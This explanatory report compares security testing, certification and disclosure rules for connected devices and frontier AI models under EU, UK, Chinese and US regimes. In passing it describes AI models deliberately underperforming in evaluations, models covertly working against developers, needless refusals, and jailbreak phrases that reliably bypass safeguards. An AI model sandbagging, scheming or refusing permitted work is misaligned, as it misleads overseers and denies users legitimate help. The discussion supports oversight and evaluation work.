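From December 2027, makers must also meet the requirements in Annex I of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Its closest equivalent to a pass mark is the rule that products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities".

The Act defines "exploitable" (usable by an adversary under practical conditions) but not "known". The Commission suggested reading "known" broadly in its draft guidance of March 2026, which the compliance vendor Sorena summarises. A vulnerability counts as known if it appears in a prominent public database, such as the CVE List. It can also count if reliable media have reported it prominently, or if the maker learned of it privately from a researcher or from its own tests.

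Suppose a scan of the baby monitor's software finds 40 matches in the CVE List. The maker can still launch, but it has to work out which flaws are real and affect its product. Some may be in a part of a video library that the monitor never runs, and others may be useful only to someone who already controls the device. If a stranger could use three of the flaws over the internet, the maker must fix those before sale. The maker would be wise to record why it dismissed the other 37, because an authority may ask after a break-in.

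On its own, this rule would reward makers for testing less, because any vulnerability they find in their own tests counts as known. Public databases limit the problem, because a maker can't claim to be unaware of a flaw listed there. Annex I also separately requires makers to "apply effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security.

The Act doesn't specify whether such a test should be a scan, a penetration test or a code review, or how often a maker should run it. The Commission's final guidance of July 2026, which is not binding, adds a little detail. According to Orrick, makers must test throughout the support period, as often as the risk warrants, and review whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different tests. A maker that ran the same scan once a year for five years would probably fall short, even if the scans found no vulnerabilities.

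The guidance is firmer about how much risk may remain. Orrick reports that a maker must judge this against the level of security the Act requires, not against its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures can't reduce a risk enough, the maker may have to change the design, remove a function or narrow the intended use. For example, a maker that can't make remote viewing secure at its target price may have to raise the price or drop the feature. The required level is still vague, because the Act requires only security that is "appropriate" given the risks.

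### What the EU expects from a frontier developer

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No generally accepted protocol exists for most of these risks. Developers therefore rely heavily on the voluntary Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter has an appendix on evaluations.

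Under the Code, a signatory runs quick, often automated tests at points it chooses during development, for example whenever training compute passes a certain amount. It must complete a full assessment before release, but doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still valid.

**Choosing scenarios.** Under the European Commission's Code, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other risks. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. For example, someone with a biology degree but no experience of dangerous pathogens might use the app for help at the points where novices usually get stuck. The scenario determines what to test. This one calls for practical troubleshooting questions, while a scenario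 about a state laboratory would call for much harder ones.

**Drawing out the model's full ability.** Unlike in most product tests, a low score in a test of dangerous abilities helps the developer, and careless testing can easily produce one. A model with one attempt and no tools may fail a hacking exercise that it would complete with a hundred attempts and a command line. Under the Code, testers should therefore use state-of-the-art techniques to elicit the model's full ability. They must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and give it the kind of tools it would have in real use. They should also guard against the model deliberately underperforming.

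Refusals cause a similar problem, because a refusal doesn't show that the model is incapable of answering. The Code therefore provides for giving testers access, where appropriate, to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible.

Signatories must test a model's safeguards against people actively trying to bypass them. The more the case for release relies on the safeguards, the more thorough this testing must be.

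**Time and resources.** The Code indicates that at least 20 business days is adequate for most risks and methods, though this is not a fixed minimum. Testers must have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find bugs that make the model look weaker than it is. The developer's report to the AI Office must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These might show an official that the model failed a task only because a tool had crashed.

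This work is expensive, and the experts who led drafting of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to do it. They warned that the EU's compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission updates it. The Code does allow simpler methods where they can conclusively rule out a risk, which should help developers of weaker models.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

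Under the Code, the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises to release a model only if the model meets them. The Code sets no score that bars a model from release, but the developer should define its risk tiers by measurable abilities and add a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are worse than it thinks.

The best argument for this approach is that nobody knows how to turn a test score into a probability of catastrophe. If officials barred models that answer more than 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, the limit would be close to arbitrary and soon out of date, and developers would have a reason to train models to score just below it.

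The argument against letting a developer decide whether its own model's risk is acceptable is that the developer earns money from the release, while other people bear much of the risk. If a competitor is about to launch, the developer will be tempted to read a borderline result generously. It can also revise its criteria, although it must record how and why. Makers of baby monitors have less freedom under the Cyber Resilience Act, since they can't use cost or commercial strategy to justify leaving a risk in place.

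Letting developers choose their own tests is easier to defend than letting them decide how much risk is acceptable. Designing a good test takes detailed knowledge of the model, and the developer has more of that than anyone else. That knowledge doesn't qualify a company to decide how much danger the public should accept. The AI Office can reject a developer's reasoning under the Act, but without an agreed threshold it would have to argue each case separately.

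### China's numerical pass marks

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. A seller's catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), lists it as "recommended", so it is not binding in itself. But it was written to support the compulsory filing process for public chatbots, and a company that ignored it would probably find filing harder.

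The standard lists 31 types of risk, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, breaches of privacy and infringement of copyright. It sets these pass marks:

| What testers measure | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
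| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% |

Only the 90% mark is in the main text. The other figures come from an appendix marked "for reference". The 90% applies to the model's output before filtering, so users should see fewer bad answers than testers do. The question banks are also meant to cover risky subjects, so a 10% failure rate in the test doesn't mean one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong.

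The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. The questions that a general-purpose model should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The EU Code sets no numerical limit on needless refusals, though they make a model less useful for legitimate work.

The standard also sets limits for training data. A developer should not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". When at least 4,000 items are later checked by hand, at least 96% should be acceptable.

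Numbers like these make it easy to compare two services, and a developer can't easily explain away a bad result. One of their weaknesses is that the 90% mark applies to the total, so every failure counts the same. The bank needs only 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism, which is 2.5% of the minimum 2,000. A model could give an unacceptable answer to all 50 and still pass comfortably if it did well on the rest.

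The samples are also fairly small. A model whose true refusal rate on questions it should refuse is 93%, below the 95% needed to pass, would still pass a test of 300 independent questions about one time in ten by luck. A developer that quietly repeated the test with fresh samples could expect to pass before long.

A further weakness is that a developer assessing its own service can write its own questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training. If the developer used the same questions for the final test, the test would mostly measure how well the model had learned them. The standard calls for monthly updates to the test banks, which helps if the new questions differ in substance from the old ones.

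Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models often.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Even a perfect score leaves room for rare failures, as Kaur's calculation showed. A simpler calculation puts an upper limit on how common they could be. Suppose testers take 3,000 random requests from the real use of a chatbot, and the model handles all of them safely. Let *p* be the true share of requests on which it fails. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one that would produce a clean sheet 5% of the time:

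(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

After *n* trials without a failure, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the "rule of three".

If the chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number might be far smaller, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the testers would need 30 million trials without a failure.

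The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If the person or program checking the answers misses half of the bad ones, the bound doubles to 0.2%, or 20,000 failures a day. This matters for technical subjects, where only an expert may be able to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

Random samples are particularly uninformative about rare subjects. If one request in 100,000 concerns dangerous pathogens, a sample of 3,000 has a 97% chance of containing none, and a clean result would then give no evidence of how the model handles such requests. Testers can write several thousand questions about pathogens instead, but those are not a random sample of real use, so the 0.1% bound would apply only to questions like the ones they wrote.

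### Why the bound does not hold against attackers

The bound describes the average request, but attackers look for one that works, and they can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who made 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A program can make that many attempts in an afternoon unless the developer notices and blocks the account.

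In practice, an attacker can do much better than random guessing, because each refusal gives some information about what to try next, and attackers share what they find. Suppose a phrase always gets past a model's safeguards but appears by chance in only one ordinary request in a billion. It would add almost nothing to the average failure rate, and 3,000 random trials would almost certainly miss it. But anyone who knew the phrase could get past the safeguards whenever they liked, even if the model's average failure rate were only one in a billion.

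Running more random trials is therefore a poor way to test safeguards. It is more useful to measure how much work skilled people need to do to get past them. Safe makers have long used this kind of measure. In one US rating system, a TL-30 safe is one whose door withstood an attack with specified tools for 30 minutes of working time. A bank can use the rating to decide how quickly its guards need to arrive, though someone may still be able to open the safe given longer. A developer could likewise report that a team of experts with a stated level of access found a reliable way through after 200 hours of work, or found none in that time.

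Such a result can go out of date, just as a clean scan of a device can. If someone publishes a better attack method, the 200 hours could shrink to minutes for everyone. Neither the EU Code nor the Chinese standard sets a number of hours that safeguards must withstand, but the Code does require signatories to test safeguards against determined adversaries and consider how the safeguards' effectiveness might change. The Chinese standard's pass marks are based on lists of questions written in advance, so meeting them shows much less about how safeguards would perform against an attacker who adapts.

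## Who carries out the checks, and how independent are they?

Most makers of consumer devices check their own products, and frontier AI developers do most of their own testing. Where the rules require an outside assessor, the company usually chooses the assessor and often pays for the work. Officials carry out few checks before release. One exception is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews security evidence before many connected medical devices can go on sale.

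From least to most independent, the main arrangements are:

| Who checks | Devices | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | British statement of compliance; most products under the Cyber Resilience Act | The developer's own tests |
| An outsider the company chooses | Approved assessment bodies in the EU; laboratories for Singapore's top two label levels | External evaluators under the EU Code; evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
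| A government | FDA review of medical devices | The EU's AI Office; China's check before launch |

### The maker's own word

A British statement of compliance records only the maker's opinion. The Cyber Resilience Act will require far more work from the maker of an ordinary product, such as a smart light bulb, but the maker will still judge the results itself.

Self-declaration is cheap, and there are too many connected products for laboratories to test them all before sale. The maker also knows its design better than any outsider. But a careless maker will worry about legal responsibility for a false declaration only if someone is likely to check later.

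American experience suggests that companies often fall short of security requirements when nobody outside the company checks. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, compares seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards. In the early years of the rules on patient records, the health department mostly let health care organisations assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread breaches of the rules, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own security. In 2019, auditors found that contractors in their sample did not consistently apply required controls such as multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win certain contracts.

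The developer of a frontier model runs most of the tests and judges the results itself, much as the maker of the light bulb does.

### When a device needs an outside assessment

The European Union put baby monitors in class I of its "important" products, a stricter category that also includes routers and password managers. A maker can avoid an outside assessment by using harmonised standards, an official substitute for them, or a suitable European certification scheme. If none of these exists for a particular requirement, an outside body must assess the monitor against it. A maker planning a launch in January 2028 therefore depends on the standards being ready in time.

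Class II products, such as firewalls, always need an outside assessment or a certificate. The strictest category, "critical" products, includes smartcards and smart meter gateways. The Commission can make certification compulsory for these products, and until it does, they follow the class II rules.

The outside assessor is called a notified body because a national government has approved it and notified the Commission. The maker of the baby monitor can choose any notified body, but must declare that it has not made the same application to another. The body then examines the technical file and sample monitors, carries out tests or has a laboratory do so, and either issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons.

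Several rules protect the independence of the body that assesses a product. It can't have helped design the product or offer consultancy that conflicts with its role. Its managers' and assessors' pay can't depend on how many products they assess or on the results. It must also tell other bodies that assess similar products about the problems behind negative results, which makes it harder for a rejected maker to find another body that doesn't know about the rejection. But the body is still a business that earns fees from makers who could have chosen a competitor.

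Buyers will learn little from the process. The notified body can release its report only with the maker's agreement, and its identification number appears beside the CE mark only if it assessed the maker's whole quality system. A monitor that an outside body examined directly will carry the same plain CE mark as one assessed only by its maker, so a parent would have to look up the declaration of conformity to tell them apart.

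There may also be too few notified bodies. The European Union asks governments to "strive to ensure" that there are enough by 11 December 2026, a year before the main duties begin. If there aren't, makers that can't assess their own products may have to delay their launches.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency runs a four-level labelling scheme for consumer devices, which is voluntary for most products but mandatory for wifi routers. At the first level, the maker declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no universal default password. At the second, the maker also declares that it has met requirements for secure development. At the third, an approved laboratory analyses the device's software for known weaknesses, and at the fourth, the laboratory must also carry out a penetration test. The label shows the level, so buyers can see whether an outside laboratory has tested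 the device or only the maker has vouched for it.

### Why a paid certificate can fail

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smartcards. Governments often require a certificate when they buy such products. The maker normally writes a security target, which sets out what the product protects and against which threats, and a laboratory tests the product against it. An accurate certificate may therefore not cover the attack a buyer is worried about.

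The maker also chooses and pays the laboratory. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) contrasts this with the advice of the Defense Department's 1970 task force that experts acting for the authority responsible for the computer system should do the testing. The US government followed that advice at first, and the NSA evaluated products itself. Under the Common Criteria, a commercial laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner can win business from a stricter one.

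A certificate can leave out a part of the product that matters for security. The IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant device in which banks kept encryption keys, earned the highest possible rating under the US standard FIPS 140. The evaluators had examined the hardware and core software, but not the program that enforced the banks' rules on who could extract keys.

That program was supposed to prevent anyone from taking out a strong 112-bit key protected only by a weak 56-bit key. An attacker could get round the rule in four steps:

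1. Have the device create two 56-bit keys.
2. Find both by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001.
3. Join them as the two halves of a 112-bit key, which the device accepted as strong.
4. Have the device export its other keys, encrypted with this one, and decrypt them.

The attacker needed at most 2 × 2⁵⁶ guesses instead of 2¹¹², about 36 quadrillion times fewer. This could happen even if the laboratory was honest and careful. A government laboratory with the same instructions would probably have missed the flaw too.

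Their other main example is the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers typed their card PINs. Its maker advertised it as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, but a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried unencrypted PINs. Murdoch and colleagues asked for the certification report but were refused, and they could not find out which laboratory had done the work. The evaluation had been carried out under a scheme run by the British banks' trade body, with no government certification body involved.

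In defence of the Common Criteria, this terminal never went through the full process, in which a government body reads the laboratory's report and grants the certificate itself. That body also licenses the laboratories, so a laboratory that is too lenient could lose its business. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost customers.

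They also accept that there were good economic reasons for using commercial laboratories, since the alternative was a single government evaluator. Certification was still slow. FCW's *GAO* (2006) reported that US agencies often found only older versions of the products they needed on the certified list. The Government Accountability Office also criticised the body running the US scheme for having no metrics or evidence that certification made products more secure.

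Poor tools can make an outside check unreliable even when the checker has no conflict of interest. The payment card industry requires scans of merchants' systems, and Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some of the scanners missed known vulnerabilities. As a result, some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

The Cyber Resilience Act handles one of these problems better than the Common Criteria do. The maker of a baby monitor can't write its own list of threats and leave out the cloud service, because the legal requirements cover the whole product. But notified bodies issue certificates without a government body approving each one. The EU therefore relies heavily on national authorities to remove lenient bodies, and the Common Criteria's record of removing them is not encouraging.

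### External evaluators for frontier models

The AI Act does not require developers to use outside evaluators, but the voluntary Code of Practice does. In Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, the European Commission asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders test each model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. The developer must give the outsiders adequate access, time and computing power. The developer can't store or analyse their test questions without permission, which makes it harder to train the model to pass.

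The first of two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already completed the process or was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on quick tests of ability, and the developer must see no new way for it to cause serious harm. This saves scarce evaluators from retesting minor updates. A much more capable flagship model should not qualify, but the developer makes the comparison itself.

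The second exemption applies if the developer can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer can then proceed without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could exploit this exemption by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. Without it, however, a few small organisations could delay a release if they were too busy to take part.

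Practice varied widely among models released in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared eight developers, relying partly on the developers' own survey answers. OpenAI listed nine outside organisations that tested GPT-5, including the British and American government institutes and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. No outside evaluator had more than three weeks of continuous access before release, which is less than the 20 business days the Code suggests. OpenAI's own staff were already using the model widely when the tests finished.

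Google DeepMind paid its evaluators but did not name them, and its own staff rated how serious their findings were. It gave at least one evaluator more than three weeks. The institute found no mention of outside testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Many evaluators could not publish freely. OpenAI had to approve anything they published based on testing before release, and had the final say over what appeared in its own safety report. Evaluators could publish without approval if they tested the released model independently, but by then the public was already using it.

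### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, were working inside the company. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. METR doesn't need approval to publish its findings, but Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted text.

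METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It therefore has less reason to please Anthropic than a paid laboratory would. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions.

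Redactions can still limit what readers are able to check. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

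Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the part of an Anthropic risk report on chemical and biological weapons, and it needs approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, will evaluate models and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is probably too large to depend on these fees, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

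OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four "embedded assessors", each with a narrower task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the division of work:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
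- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Under Apollo's terms, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The limits on publishing what staff say in conversation are stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions.

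OpenAI's chief executive promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the company has not delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

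Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. The companies were reportedly worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

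METR's arrangement at Anthropic goes well beyond what the EU Code requires. But the companies still choose their evaluators, and none of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a release.

### Checks by government officials

A sock that measures a baby's blood oxygen and warns of danger may be a medical device, unlike an ordinary baby monitor. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has since March 2023 set binding security requirements for connected medical devices whose makers must apply to the FDA before selling them. The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, show that its processes give reasonable assurance of security, and list the device's software components. The FDA can keep the device off the market if the evidence is inadequate.

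In non-binding guidance, the FDA also recommends that device makers submit a threat model and penetration test results, with details of how independent the testers were. Its reviewers mainly read documents and don't normally attack the device themselves. The maker still produces or commissions most of the evidence, but the FDA makes its decision independently.

The EU's AI Office has new powers to gather its own evidence, and a developer can't choose the officials or outside experts who test its model, or veto their findings. In this respect the Office is more independent than the FDA, although developers don't need its approval to release a model. In the United States, federal testing of frontier models remains formally voluntary.

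The AI Office's main limit is staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Safety unit. If the rules cover the 5 to 15 developers those experts expected, 36 people would be roughly two to seven per developer, compared with the six people METR has at Anthropic alone.

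This is still a far easier job than enforcing the US rules on patient records, which cover more than a million organisations. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. A few dozen specialists could examine a handful of AI developers quite closely, if the Commission can recruit people with the right skills.

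### RAND's options for AI

Besides comparing the seven regimes, Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They identified four things a security regime needs: a capable organisation to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, companies were less likely to comply.

They then proposed four approaches for frontier developers and rated the trade-offs:

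| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Under the first approach, Congress would create a new institute with the power to inspect developers, try to break into their systems and suspend their operations. The second would apply only to companies that want federal business. The second and third would use outside auditors, while the fourth would offer developers help such as government penetration testing and intelligence about attackers.

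These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Mitch and colleagues say too little public data exists to determine which existing regime produces the best security. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies. Their proposals mainly concern protecting models from theft and tampering, so they would not settle who should judge whether a model's abilities are too dangerous to release.

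The choice between these approaches need not be permanent. The North American electricity industry ran voluntary reliability standards for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. The industry's own standards body eventually asked for legal powers, and Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

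## How must companies handle flaws that outsiders find?

Testing before release misses flaws, and outsiders often find them once a product is on sale. British law requires makers of devices such as baby monitors to tell outsiders where to report flaws. The EU will require makers to have a complete vulnerability disclosure policy from December 2027, and since September 2026 they have had to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw. AI developers must report serious incidents, but few rules require them to accept an outsider's report that a model behaves dangerously.

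### From first report to published fix

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the maker about a flaw first and holds back the details until a fix is ready or a deadline passes. Suppose a researcher who owns a baby monitor suspects that changing one digit in a web address would open another family's video. The process usually runs like this:

1. The researcher confirms the flaw on a second monitor of their own, to avoid watching strangers, and sends the maker instructions for reproducing it.
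2. The maker acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The researcher and the maker agree on a date for publication.
4. The maker writes and tests a fix and checks whether its other products have the same flaw. If the fault lies in another company's component, that company has to join in.
5. The maker releases the update and tells owners what to do.
6. The researcher publishes the details, often a few weeks later so that owners have time to install the update.

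Many flaws also receive a CVE number, an international identifier. *Von PHP2Shell bis NISG 2026* (2026), a guide from the Austrian law firm Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners, explains that getting one is a separate and generally voluntary step. If the maker doesn't reply, Austria's national incident response team can mediate, and the finder can contact the team anonymously.

Without a deadline, a maker could leave a reported flaw unfixed for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If the maker releases one in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that mediates between makers and people who report flaws, normally allows 45 days. Some finders grant extensions because a rigid deadline can hurt owners when a fix is difficult, for example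 when a chip supplier has to change its own code first.

Details of a flaw can also leak before updates are released. Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners cite press reports that this happened with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that could let attackers steal data or run their own code remotely.

### What a device maker owes the finder

In Britain, the maker must state alongside its contact point when anyone who reports a flaw will get an acknowledgement, and when they will get progress updates until the flaw is resolved. It must provide this information free, in English and without asking for personal details. The law doesn't set the times, so a maker could promise an acknowledgement within a day or within three months. This duty also doesn't require the maker to fix the flaw.

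The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires more. From December 2027, the maker must "put in place and enforce" a policy on coordinated disclosure and supply a contact address with the product. It must fix vulnerabilities without delay. Once an update is available, it must publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the products affected and what owners should do. If publication would be too risky, it may wait until owners have had a chance to install the update.

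British law is more specific than the Act about when a company must acknowledge a report, since the Act sets no time. Many makers have no policy on receiving reports. A maker that publishes a policy inviting them could still threaten to sue someone who sends one, because neither law protects the researcher from a lawsuit.

### The 24-hour rule

Article 14 of the Act requires makers to notify the authorities of "actively exploited" vulnerabilities (where there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw) and severe security incidents, such as an attacker putting malicious code into an update. A researcher's report doesn't by itself trigger this EU duty. Makers send these notifications through a platform that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, built and runs.

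| Stage | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | The countries where the maker knows the product is available |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware | The general nature of the flaw and attack, and any measures owners can take |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Severity, impact, details of the fix and anything known about the attacker |
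| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the fuller notification | Severity, impact, likely cause and remedies |

The 14-day period begins only when a fix or workaround exists, so Article 14 sets no deadline for producing one. The Act's separate duty to fix vulnerabilities doesn't apply until December 2027. Until then, a maker could report an attack on time and leave the flaw unfixed without breaking the Act, though it must tell affected owners about the flaw. If the maker doesn't do this in good time, the authorities can inform them.

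The hardest question is when the maker becomes "aware". According to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, the Commission's answer is that a maker must assess every warning sign immediately, and the reporting period starts once the maker is sufficiently certain from that assessment that someone is exploiting a flaw in the product. The maker can't wait for a full investigation.

If a parent emails at 4.30 p.m. on a Friday, during office hours, to say that a stranger is talking through the monitor, and nobody reads the email until Monday, the notification may already be late. If the parent writes on Saturday and nobody is working, the notification period doesn't start, because the Act doesn't require weekend cover. A maker that answers its email at weekends can therefore face an earlier deadline than one that doesn't.

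The reporting duty extends to flaws in other companies' components. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre says in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that the maker of the final product must report such a flaw once it confirms that its product is affected. According to Mondaq, the duty also covers old products whose support has ended. Micro and small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but the later deadlines apply to them in full.

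Dan Jones, an adviser at the security company Tanium, argues in *Cyber resilience reporting* that every hour of paperwork delays the patch, because the engineers who write the notice are often the ones trying to fix the flaw. The early warning needs very little information, so this is a stronger objection to the 72-hour notification, which a small maker may have to write during the attack.

### How the launch went

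The platform opened on 11 September 2026, the day the duty began. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) noted that the platform still had no published address six days before the opening. ENISA published the address and the user manual on 10 September, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, so companies had no chance to rehearse.

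Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the first version of the platform worked only in English and that companies had to type each notification into a web form because their own systems couldn't connect to it. A maker must choose the right national response team, generally the one in the country where it makes its security decisions. If it chooses the wrong one, its notification may be invalid and it has to file again. Ireland has set up an email address for urgent warnings in case the platform goes down, but an email doesn't satisfy the legal duty.

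Article 15 of the Act lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national team or ENISA, but outsiders can't yet do so through the platform. ENISA has postponed that feature without giving a date. A researcher ignored by a manufacturer still has to contact a national team directly.

Many companies were unprepared for the Act. Only 29% of companies surveyed by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, knew what it meant for them, and 28% had never heard of it, according to etailment's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The survey covered 1,003 companies with at least ten employees and wasn't limited to manufacturers, so it probably overstates how many companies with duties under the Act were unprepared.

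There is no sign that the platform failed. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* records an upgrade to version 1.3 on 4 November. The next day, after cyberattacks on refrigeration systems, EU authorities publicly reminded makers of the reporting duty (WAM, *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems*, 2026). On 1 December, heise online reported that the German government's first assessment found that reporting works but that testing bodies and capacity still fall short. ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications isn't due until September 2028, so outsiders may wait a long time to learn whether the notifications help.

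### China's 48 hours, and the objection to it

Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. The duty applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw and no fix exists. The rules also generally bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix, and from giving undisclosed details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker.

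In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the flaw in Log4j and told the volunteers who maintain the software, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well.

The main objection is that the state could use the flaws to attack others before a fix exists. In *Sleight of Hand*, an Atlantic Council report, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced how reports to the ministry can reach bodies linked to China's Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules might explain a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws. This evidence is suggestive, but neither source showed that any particular mandatory report led to an attack.

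Dozens of security specialists made a similar objection to the EU's plans in an open letter in October 2023, warning that a store of unpatched flaws, shared among many government agencies, would attract hackers and tempt intelligence services. The EU duty is much narrower than the Chinese one because it covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about. The maker also describes only the "general nature" of the attack in its 72-hour notification.

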